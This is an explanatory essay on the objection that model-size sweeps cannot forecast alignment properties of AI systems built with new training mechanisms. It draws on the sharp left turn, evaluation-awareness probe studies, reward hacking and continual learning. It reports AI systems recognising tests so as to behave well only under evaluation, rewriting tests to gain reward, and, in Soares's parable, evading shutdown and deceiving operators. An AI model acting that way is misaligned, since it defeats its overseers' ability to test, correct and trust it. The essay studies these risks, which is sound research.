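# The objection that model-size sweeps miss capability gains from new mechanisms

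## What does a model-size sweep measure, and what does it hold fixed?

In a model-size sweep, researchers measure one property in AI models of several sizes, all built and trained in the same or nearly the same way, and look for a trend. Size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network; a "7B" model has seven billion of them. The method comes from research on how well models perform. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies whether AI systems do what their developers intend, have adopted it to find out whether a tendency such as dishonesty grows or fades as models get larger.

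One objection to this use is that dangerous capability may come from a new kind of training or generalization that no model in the sweep has, so the trend would describe the wrong systems. The idea goes back to the "sharp left turn", a name the AI safety researcher Nate Soares used in 2022 for a predicted point at which an AI's capabilities generalize far beyond training but its alignment does not. The strength of the objection depends first on what a sweep varies and what it holds fixed.

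### How developers make a language model

Most sweeps study large language models, which developers train in stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training is the training that follows. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data went into a model, describes the usual techniques. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on curated examples of good answers. Direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from another model that imitates human judgement. Where a program can check the answer, the score may come from that program instead, and researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

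A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Its performance depends heavily on test-time compute, the computation used to run it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model solved 56% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition at its lowest reasoning setting and 96% at its highest, with the same parameters. Developers can also add a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or helper agents.

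A model's recipe is everything about how it is built and trained except its size: architecture, data, training stages, algorithms and settings. A mechanism is a process by which a system gains or uses capability, such as next-word training, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, or long reasoning at run time. An alignment property is a measurable tendency that is relevant to whether a system does what its developers intend, such as honesty or the rate of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, as when a coding model rewrites the tests its program was supposed to pass.

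### Scaling laws and the appeal of small experiments

Sweeps owe their standing to scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources that went into it. A simple one has the form

loss = E + A·N^(−α)

where loss is the prediction error that pre-training drives down and N is the number of parameters. E is a floor, the error that remains however large the model becomes. A sets how much error lies above the floor, and α how quickly that part shrinks with size. If α were 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in N would halve it.

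Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller version, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). If researchers hold D fixed, the last term is a constant, and a curve fitted on size alone includes it in the floor. The data mixture, architecture and training algorithm are also fixed, and they all help to determine E, A and α, but their separate contributions can't be worked out from the curve.

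Such laws are appealing largely because large training runs are expensive. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the promise as "study a model cheaply at the small scale, then extrapolate to the large." This can work very well. According to *About Delphi*, the hosting company FriendliAI's page for a suite of open models, the developers, the Marin team, registered a forecast for their largest run, a 25B model, before seeing the result. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

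However, every run in that suite followed a single scaling recipe, and the forecast depends heavily on this condition. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes extrapolation as something researchers do within a model family, and distinguishes two ways it can go wrong. First, uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast's error band as the target moves away from the pilot runs. Second, a change in the training algorithm or the data can alter the curve itself. The error band reflects only the first problem, because its calculation assumes the curve's form.

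### A sweep of evaluation awareness

Alignment researchers want to extrapolate quantities that are less well-behaved than loss, such as evaluation awareness, a model's internal ability to tell a test from real use. Safety testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but a model that can recognize a test might behave well only during tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* had already reported an internal distinction of this kind in one 70B model. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) then looked for it in 15 open models (by their count) from four families, ranging from 0.27B to 70B parameters.

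The researchers used linear probes, a simple way to read information out of a network. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers ran 203 pairs of prompts through each model, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a test and the other suggesting ordinary use. For each layer, they averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and subtracted the ordinary-use average from the test average, which gave a direction pointing from "real use" towards "test". They then scored 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, an existing benchmark that labels prompts as testing or deployment, by how far each prompt's activations lay along that direction.

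They graded the probes by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For each model, they kept the best-performing layer and plotted the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 against the model's size. The distance grew with size, in what they describe as a power law. They write that this law "enables forecasting deceptive behavior in future larger models," which is the kind of inference the objection targets.

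The fit is looser than that sentence suggests. Chaudhary and colleagues draw a smoothed trend line but give no exponent in the text. They name only ten models in the four families: five of Google's Gemma 3, two of Microsoft's Phi-3, two of Meta's Llama 3.1 and one of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They left out Alibaba's Qwen models, whose awareness did not rise with size, saying that Qwen's training data may have included benchmark questions. The largest Gemma 3 model also did not fit the pattern. They scored each model by its best layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score.

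*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that linear probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed to generalize across free-form prompts. Some of the measured "awareness" may therefore be recognition of formatting. Even real awareness would not establish deceptive behaviour, since a model can detect that it is being tested and act no differently.

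### How far the recipe varied

Chaudhary and colleagues present the agreement between families as a strength because it suggests that the law holds across training approaches. The four families were trained quite differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pre-training by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's predictions, followed by reinforcement learning on human feedback, code execution and checkable mathematics answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization. Phi-3's developers focused on the data, which *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes as heavily filtered web text plus synthetic text. GPT-OSS is a reasoning model that OpenAI post-trained with techniques similar to those it used for o3.

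Even size can mean different things. The GPT-OSS model in the sweep has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token, because it routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Training data also varies within Gemma 3, where Google trained the 27B model on 14 trillion tokens and the 1B model on 2 trillion.

This variety of models does not test the effect of training recipe. Only Gemma 3 had more than two sizes in the sweep, the only 70B model was a Llama, and the only model with o3-style reasoning training appeared at a single size. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the 70B model scored high because of its size or because of Meta's training.

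Later work with denser sampling found a less regular pattern. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied similar probes and the same benchmark to 11 models. Across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5B to 0.792 at 3B, dropped to 0.690 at 7B and was 0.730 at 32B. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.756 at 2B to 0.586 at 27B. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorized the benchmark and found none, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

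Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used a behavioural measure instead. They had 37 open models classify transcripts as tests or real conversations, and they call detection "a training law more than a scaling law." A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07 to AUROC. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Taken at face value, this one change in training improved detection as much as a fivefold to several-hundredfold increase in size.

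Same-size comparisons agree that training matters but differ on which stage. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed the Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish a copy from each training stage. The internal signal was present after pre-training, strengthened with supervised fine-tuning and then stayed stable. The 32B model's written answers changed more. A judge model found at least a weak sign of test awareness in 0.9% of them after pre-training, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% in the reasoning version. Nayan and colleagues, by contrast, found no reliable gain from switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that the reasoning variants of three larger models showed 9 to 31 percentage points more awareness than their ordinary variants. The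 tests and models differed, so both results may be right.

### What a sweep leaves out

The measured property can be written as P(N, m), where N is the model's size and m is the mechanism behind its capabilities. A sweep under one recipe measures P at several values of N but with a single mechanism, m₀, so the fitted curve estimates P(N, m₀). A forecast for a larger model with a new mechanism m₁ needs P(N, m₁), and the sweep provides no data on how that differs from P(N, m₀).

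Careful design improves the estimate of P(N, m₀) but does not help estimate the difference. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, ran a much better controlled sweep than the one on evaluation awareness. They trained 255 models themselves on one architecture, made the training settings explicit functions of size and compute, and repeated the sweep on three datasets. They then measured the probability each model gave to risky answers to questions about AI behaviour. Answers that favoured self-improvement, influence or self-replication became more likely with scale. Answers in the "scheming" and "incorrigibility" (resisting correction) groups stayed flat or became less likely. All of these models had pre-training only, and Held and colleagues leave the effect of post-training to future work.

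Suppose a laboratory trains models of 1B, 3B, 10B, 30B and 100B parameters under recipe A, gives each one 10,000 tasks, and finds that each hacks its reward on about 1% of them. Sampling error leaves each estimate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. A straight line fitted to the points against the logarithm of size is flat, and extending it to a 1,000B model gives about 0.7% to 1.3%. Now the laboratory adopts recipe B, which adds a long stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The sweep would have produced the same results whether B's rate was 1% or 13%. Testing more models or more tasks under A would narrow the error bars but give no information about B's rate. To apply the result to B, a researcher needs a further premise, for instance that past changes of recipe have moved the rate only slightly.

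One shortcut is to treat a better recipe as extra size. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure the improvement from a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% on a benchmark, and 55% once its developers have taught it to use a search engine. If a model without the search engine would need compute 5C to reach 55%, the compute-equivalent gain is 5C/C = 5. This figure applies to one benchmark and one model family, and the same method may have a much larger or smaller gain elsewhere.

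A compute-equivalent gain expresses a difference in capability as extra compute, but the same conversion may not work for an alignment property. In the invented example, the reward hacking rate under recipe A is 1% at every size. Someone who treated B as A with five times the compute would predict a rate of 1% for B, and would predict the same for a gain of 50 or 500 times. If B's true rate is 13%, no model size under A matches it.

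## What exactly does the objection claim?

The objection takes its main idea from the sharp left turn, which Soares described in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across subjects about as flexibly as people can, and not about model-size sweeps. To apply his argument to sweeps, the objection needs premises that he did not state, but it does not need all of his predictions.

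### The sharp left turn

Soares starts from generalization, which is success in situations unlike those in training. He guesses that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. This AI could threaten the whole world more or less by itself. It probably wouldn't need training on its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolving to build rockets.

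He expects this because good capabilities form "something like an attractor well." An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because the same simple logic underlies them all. For example, an AI that learns to forecast the weather and an AI that learns to trade shares both do better if they drop beliefs that the evidence contradicts. On this view, a system trained far enough should slide into the well whichever route its developers took, and this slide is the "sharp left turn."

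The well has what Soares calls a free parameter, a quantity that the theory leaves open, which here is the system's goal. Accurate beliefs and good plans help with almost any goal, so the pull towards capability doesn't favour the one the developers had in mind. It can even work against the developers. A capable planner has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal, because it can't achieve much after its operators switch it off. Soares expects this incentive to overwhelm earlier training that taught the system to accept shutdown.

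He illustrates the argument with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulated environments to pursue objectives that operators describe in English. The systems learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, which the team treats as practice for accepting shutdown. They learn not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for limiting side effects, and they answer questions about moral dilemmas as well as they answer other questions. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. This lesson about accurate thinking carries over well, but the shutdown training does not, and the system starts to avoid shutdown and deceives its operators when that is useful.

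If OpenMind had run a model-size sweep before the turn, it would probably have found good results at every size. Soares predicts that AIs will improve on various alignment measures before the turn, which will create a false sense of security. On his view, people should therefore expect a favourable trend whether or not a failure is coming.

Soares has in mind intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", not recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and so becomes better at redesigning itself. He accepts that a turn could happen that way, but notes that humans outstrip other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds. He offers no experimental evidence for the turn, and at one point describes himself as "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it."

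Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made much of the same argument earlier in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He attributes the difference between capabilities and goals to feedback. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training penalizes, and the correction tends to help the system elsewhere too. A goal that matches the developers' intention on every training example but differs from it in other situations receives no penalty. Yudkowsky compares training a capable system to accept correction with training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 only when asked for 222 + 222. The training might work on familiar problems, but he thinks it would very likely fail on new ones.

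Yudkowsky also argues that tests on weaker systems may miss problems that appear only above a certain level of intelligence, even without any new mechanism. His example is an AI that behaves better than it otherwise would to fool its developers. If that problem is about average in how early it appears, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it does. Researchers could try to provoke problems early, but they would have to know which ones to provoke.

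### Separate claims within the argument

The sharp left turn combines several predictions, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, separated out these claims:

1. Capabilities will generalize far, so that an AI performs well in many domains for which its developers never optimized it.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
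3. People will be unable to prevent the transition or align the system through it. They may not notice in time, or they may notice and make too little progress.

They add two optional predictions that would raise the risk: that abilities in different domains will generalize at the same time, and that the change will come as a sudden jump. They also suggest that an AI could become more capable outside the training process by writing notes for its own later use, searching for prompts that improve its performance, or acquiring a general method of learning that replaces its narrower skills.

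Krakovna and colleagues give two possible reasons why alignment techniques fail on a new system. The system may get its capability "through something new", or it may reach a qualitatively higher level of capability by scaling up the same mechanisms. The objection claims that model-size sweeps miss the first kind of gain.

The objection is that sweeps miss increases caused by a new kind of training, which a bigger sweep would not help to find. It does not concern increases that a sweep misses because it stops at too small a size. For example, suppose the invented laboratory from the previous section, whose sweep was flat at 1%, builds a 1,000B model with the same recipe and finds that it hacks its reward on 20% of tasks. A bigger sweep would have found this increase, though perhaps only by creating the dangerous system.

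### The objection as a set of premises

In the notation of the previous section, with m₀ as the sweep's shared mechanism, the objection runs as follows:

1. The capability that makes a future system dangerous may come through a different mechanism, m₁.
2. The property can depend on the mechanism as well as on size.
3. No model in the sweep uses m₁.
4. Therefore the sweep's error bars, which describe uncertainty about P(N, m₀), do not cover P(N, m₁).

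Soares's original post does not include the premise about a new mechanism. In it, he describes a system that slides into the capabilities well if developers push it far enough, which more of the same training might achieve. He comes closer to the premise in a follow-up post on other researchers' plans, where he warns that an AI's recent gains "might not have come from gradient descent," the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. He imagines a colleague replying that every training update makes a system a little more capable and a little better aligned. He answers that he expects many of the gains to come from elsewhere, as much of human ability comes from culture and textbooks. He also contrasts systems that take the turn with systems that "ground along today's scaling curves".

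Steven Byrnes states the premise outright in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He predicts that superintelligence will come from a learning algorithm that nobody has yet found, and that today's curves relating computation to performance will be irrelevant to it. In an earlier post, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes suggested that the sharp left turn might begin when someone trains a system from scratch with a better algorithm, though he thought a more gradual transition was more likely than a jump within one training run.

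The premise that alignment properties depend on the mechanism comes partly from Soares. He grants that capability and alignment may be closely linked in present systems, but sees no reason to assume that the link will survive the turn. He expects alignment to break, which is a much stronger claim than the objection requires. The premise is only that the measured value may change, and there is some direct evidence for that. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that extra training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI had less effect further from the training distribution, where the effect of more reinforcement learning outweighed it.

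The dependence may extend to the measuring tools. Soares discusses a proposal to train a second network that reports what the main system knows, and warns that this network may stop working when the main system develops unfamiliar concepts. The same could happen to the linear probes in the evaluation awareness studies. A direction that separates tests from real use in one kind of model may mean something else, or nothing, in a system that works differently. In that case, researchers could not simply apply the old probe to the new system and compare the results.

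The premise that no model in the sweep uses m₁ and the conclusion about error bars are additions to Soares's argument. Whether the premise is true depends on the experiment. If m₁ is a known method, such as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, researchers can make the premise false by training some models in the sweep with it. If nobody has invented m₁ yet, the premise is true of every sweep anyone could run today. The objection can therefore stop applying to one mechanism and still apply to another that hasn't been invented.

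The objection does not depend on much of the sharp left turn, such as a sudden jump, simultaneous gains in every domain, a world that fails to respond, or an attractor well. Someone who thinks Soares is wrong about how AGI will develop can therefore consistently hold that a sweep under one recipe is a poor guide to systems built with another.

### The weak and strong forms

People who make the objection disagree about how much we can still learn from a sweep. The weak form of the objection is that sweeps understate the uncertainty about systems with new mechanisms, and the strong form is that sweeps provide almost no information about such systems.

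A simple model makes the difference exact. Suppose that a researcher, before seeing any data, is equally uncertain about P(N, m₀) and P(N, m₁) and describes each with a bell curve of standard deviation σ. Let ρ be the correlation between them in the researcher's judgement: 0 if learning one value tells the researcher nothing about the other, and 1 if it settles the other completely. A perfect sweep would reveal P(N, m₀) exactly. The uncertainty that remains about P(N, m₁) is then

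σ·√(1 − ρ²)

If ρ is 1, none of the original standard deviation remains, and someone who reads a future system's value straight off the curve is assuming something like this. If ρ is 0.8, 60% remains, and if ρ is 0.5, 87% remains. The strong form of the objection amounts to the claim that ρ is close to 0. The weak form allows any value between the extremes, but it can still be a serious problem, because even with a correlation of 0.5, a flawless sweep removes only 13% of the standard deviation. Researchers have to estimate ρ from cases in which the mechanism did change, because the sweep contains no measurement under m₁.

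Thane Ruthenis defended a version of the strong form in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). On this view, findings about language models are correct but concern a different class of system from the human-like agents that worry AI safety researchers. In Ruthenis's scenario, a researcher correctly concludes that current systems are safe, then finds a small change to the architecture that removes a limit on their abilities. The researcher doesn't notice that the safety conclusion depended on that limit, still thinks of the new system as a language model and therefore as safe, and scales it up.

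The scenario shows how a true finding can stop holding without anyone noticing. It does not show that ρ is near 0, since that depends on how much the new system has in common with the old one. Ruthenis assumes they would have little in common, on the grounds that language models cannot become AGI. A reviewer of the essay disputed this and pointed out that the boundary of the class is unclear, since it is hard to say whether a language model with reinforcement learning on its chain of thought still belongs to it. The reviewer also argued that agency could arise in a system that learns to predict text, because much text records the decisions of agents. In the discussion, Ruthenis conceded that the essay's title might not have been the most accurate one and agreed that current training gives some information about how optimization pressures work, which moves the position towards the weak form.

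### Missing evidence and evidence of danger

Both forms of the objection reduce how much a sweep should change someone's mind, but neither is a reason to think that a new mechanism will be dangerous. Suppose a researcher initially sees a 10% chance that a future system with mechanism m₁ will hack its reward often, then sees a sweep in which the rate of reward hacking stays flat at 1%. If the strong form is right, the researcher's estimate should stay at 10%. If the weak form is right, it should fall somewhat, perhaps to 8%.

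The same reasoning applies to alarming results, such as the upward trends Held and colleagues found for some kinds of risky answer. Someone who accepts the strong form of the objection can't dismiss reassuring sweeps as uninformative about systems with new mechanisms while citing worrying sweeps as evidence about those systems.

Soares's argument for danger rests on the free parameter and the incentive to avoid shutdown, and the absence of data from m₁ doesn't strengthen it. A commenter in the online discussion of *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* made a related point about the move from AI systems whose mistakes people survive to systems whose mistakes are fatal. The commenter said the two situations differ but "might be similar in the relevant respects", much as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Abstract arguments about the difference don't establish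 that the risk of failure is high. The comparison is limited, though, because people have shipped many machines and know that they usually work after being shipped. The equivalent evidence for AI would be a record of past changes in mechanism and what happened to alignment properties each time.

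## Why expect a mechanism that today's sweeps have not sampled?

The objection's first premise is that a future system's dangerous capability may come from a mechanism that no model in the sweep has. People who expect such a mechanism usually point to either human evolution or autonomous learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge without new teaching from outside.

### The argument from human evolution

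Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, and by this one criterion it produced brains that learn within a lifetime. Humans went on to develop farming, writing and nuclear weapons, which played no part in the selection of our ancestors. Steven Byrnes points out in the comments on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that people today have basically the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, who were making stone tools. A sweep over brain size would have missed nearly all of the growth in ability since then, because the size didn't change.

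Soares adds that human goals did not follow the original criterion, genetic fitness. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they can't reason about genetic fitness. Humans can, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Behaviour that served fitness in the ancestral environment stopped doing so once people could change their environment.

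According to Byrnes's summary, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think this overstates the failure. They argue that humans have done fairly well by the standard of fitness, because humans are not extinct, still have children and may one day spread much further.

### Pope's reply and the rejoinders

In 2023 Quintin Pope, who writes about AI alignment, replied that the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Evolution can change only the genome, while most learning happens in each animal's brain and is lost when the animal dies. Pope assumes that a brain updates twice a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion times for each step of evolution. Culture then let people pass some of that learning to their children. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than the genome.

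Gradient descent wastes much less than evolution did, because it sets the network's weights directly, so what a model learns in training stays in the model. Pope argues that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that trains it, and let it run unsupervised. He considers this an obviously dangerous way to build a system.

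Pope makes a related point about goals in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Natural selection could not have removed the taste for ice cream because ancestral Africa had none, but AI developers can see a model do something they dislike and train against it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that Pope's conditions are too strict. He thinks an inner learner could cause trouble whether or not anyone built it on purpose. It would need to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, but not billions of times stronger, and supervision would need to be inadequate but not absent.

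Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast if AI systems start doing AI research or gathering their own training data. Mowshowitz answers that both look a lot like what people did with culture. Pope expects developers to be able to study these processes in current systems before they become dangerous. Mowshowitz replies that this assumes the findings will carry over to later systems, which the objection disputes.

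The two also disagree about what counts as evidence. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, Pope put the question in terms of probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that optimization processes in general tend to produce such jumps, and let J be the jump that humans made. Then

P(G | J) = P(J | G)·P(G) / [P(J | G)·P(G) + P(J | not G)·P(not G)]

Everyone in the debate agrees that P(J | G) is close to 1. On Pope's reading, Soares needs P(J | not G) to be close to 0 for the human case to be strong evidence for G. Pope thinks that probability is close to 1, because the loss of learning at death explains the jump without any general tendency.

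Suppose someone gives G a 20% probability. Seeing the human jump, J, raises that to about 96% if P(J | not G) is 0.01, to 33% if it is 0.5, and to only 21% if it is 0.95.

Mowshowitz argues that the human case must be some evidence for a sharp left turn. If civilization had taken millions of years of steady gains, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would have treated this as evidence against one. He is right, but the size of the update depends on P(J | not G), and at 0.95 it is one percentage point. So "no evidence" is a slight overstatement if Pope is right about the cause and a large one if he is wrong.

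It is hard to be very confident about why human culture took off. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, through imitation and parental teaching, so learning was not entirely lost between generations before humans. If culture took off for a reason other than the ability to pass on learning, such as a small change that let ideas build on one another, an equivalent in AI is harder to rule out.

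Recent AI systems have also become a little more like the evolutionary case, because a reasoning model that works through a long chain of thought does something like learning within a lifetime. But its developers can train on the text of that reasoning, and every chain starts from weights that already contain a great deal of human knowledge.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the evolution argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding than natural selection. Breeders choose the traits they want and can look at the results, but they still get traits nobody wanted, such as the breathing trouble of flat-faced dogs.

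If we accept the evolution argument, it shows that an optimization process can produce a learner whose later gains come from another source, and whose behaviour can then move away from the original criterion. It doesn't identify the mechanism in AI, and because evolution is a single case, it doesn't show how often this happens. If Pope is right, the case gives almost no reason to expect a new mechanism in AI, but there may be other reasons.

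### Byrnes's three ingredients of autonomous learning

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach many detailed lessons. He thinks Pope leaves something out, though. Pope's account concentrates on how much learners can pass on to one another, and language models are already good at absorbing what people know. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes argues that open-ended progress needs three ingredients:

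- generation, which means producing new ideas or variations
- selection, which means keeping the ones that work
- accumulation, which means building further ideas on the ones already kept, without any fixed end

His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them any new data.

Some AI systems have learned from their own attempts in narrow areas. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, improved at chess by playing against itself, with a chess simulator determining who had won. In mathematics, an AI can propose proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and learn from those that pass.

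Byrnes distinguishes two ways of judging ideas. One is checking them against something outside the learner, such as an experiment, a chess simulator or the proof assistant Lean. The other is internal discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else one knows. Evolution relies wholly on outside checks. Mathematicians built most of their subject by discernment, long before proof assistants existed, and most human progress has used both.

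The difference matters because military strategy, macroeconomics and running a company have no equivalent of the Lean proof checker. Even where experiments are possible, Byrnes thinks discernment is the bottleneck, because people need it to decide which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean. A sceptic could answer that fields without outside checks make little progress anyway, which Byrnes considers partly true but greatly overstated.

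In early 2025 he judged that no public AI model had all three ingredients to any significant degree. Models could generate ideas and often judge them sensibly, but their judgements did not accumulate. A scientist who discovers an error drops the belief for good, and the next textbook leaves it out. A language model that finds an error keeps the correction only while it remains in the context window, the text the model can use at one time. The next conversation starts from the same weights, without the correction.

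A commenter suggested that capabilities would grow fairly smoothly with computing power, so developers could learn from each generation of models. Byrnes replied that autonomous learning is "a different axis" of improvement, unrelated to scaling. If he is right, a sweep over model size can't detect the effects of autonomous learning, since none of the models in the sweep can do it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

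Byrnes wrote in the same post that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture, though he joked that he hadn't checked the news for several hours. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled and that a second, independently written checker also found no errors.

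This achievement fits the outside-check kind of learning well. Lean can check with certainty whether a step is valid, so an AI can try a huge number of steps and keep the valid ones. Later proofs can use anything Lean has accepted, so progress accumulates in files without requiring any change to the model's weights.

But Lean doesn't show which line of attack is worth months of work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and then steered Claude towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. So the judgment about what to try came partly from an expert and, apparently, partly from the model.

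The expert's role may not always be so large. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*, which contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

The proof shows how far a language model can go when it has a perfect checker and a place to store its results. It is weaker evidence about fields that have neither, which are the fields Byrnes worries about most.

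### Learning that persists between tasks

The missing accumulation has become a research topic known as continual learning. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes how developers usually train a language model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. The model learns nothing lasting from its users.

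Developers mostly work around this with text. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning as context management, which means choosing what text to put in front of the model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes systems that write notes for later use and summarize their own work when the context window fills up. These methods can fail, as when Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a stored note about an apple when it was irrelevant, though Claude ignored it. The post expects such memory to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

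Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. In late October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described released models as largely static. It proposed a "sleep" phase in which a model would build new facts into its long-term knowledge without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills that often occurs when a network trains on new material.

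People disagree about whether notes are enough. In the discussion of his 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes imagines a language model trained on data with no trace of linear algebra, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Someone who doesn't know what a matrix is can't understand eigenvectors, and a network has a fixed number of layers, each of which can build only on the ones before it. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to learn all the intermediate ideas in one pass. Writing more notes would not help, because the model would read them with the same unchanged weights. A student with the same books would eventually understand the notes because studying would slowly change her brain.

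One commenter replied that a model could write explanations suited to itself, which its early layers could turn into usable concepts. Reinforcement learning could train it to write better ones, and automating AI research may not require learning as deep as reinventing linear algebra. The thread doesn't settle the question, because nobody had run the experiment. The Riemann proof doesn't either, because Claude had been trained on the existing literature. One number theorist told *Quanta* that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

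What a sweep can measure depends on whether continual learning changes the scaffold or the weights. If it takes the form of notes, it changes the scaffold, and researchers can include it in experiments now. They can read the notes, delete them and run the same model again. If it changes the weights, the alignment property also depends on how long the system has been in use. The earlier notation then needs a third variable, P(N, m, t), where t is the time since release, and a sweep of newly trained models covers only t = 0. Suppose the reward hacking rate is 1% at release for every model size. Six months later, a copy that has been learning in a hospital and a copy that has been learning in a bank would be different systems, and the sweep would include neither.

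If Byrnes's account of autonomous learning is right, frozen models lack a specific mechanism. The account also gives a reason to expect alignment properties to change, since a system that keeps learning will meet options and ideas that its developers never tested. It does not establish that the change will be for the worse.

### Brain-like AGI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts a new learning algorithm, a much bigger change than better memory for language models. His main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He regards it as more or less a single general learning algorithm that starts with random connections and is repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming,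 science and rockets.

This shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that developers will find it before language models reach the same abilities. Byrnes believes language models never will, and much of his case depends on this, but he says he won't argue for it in the post.

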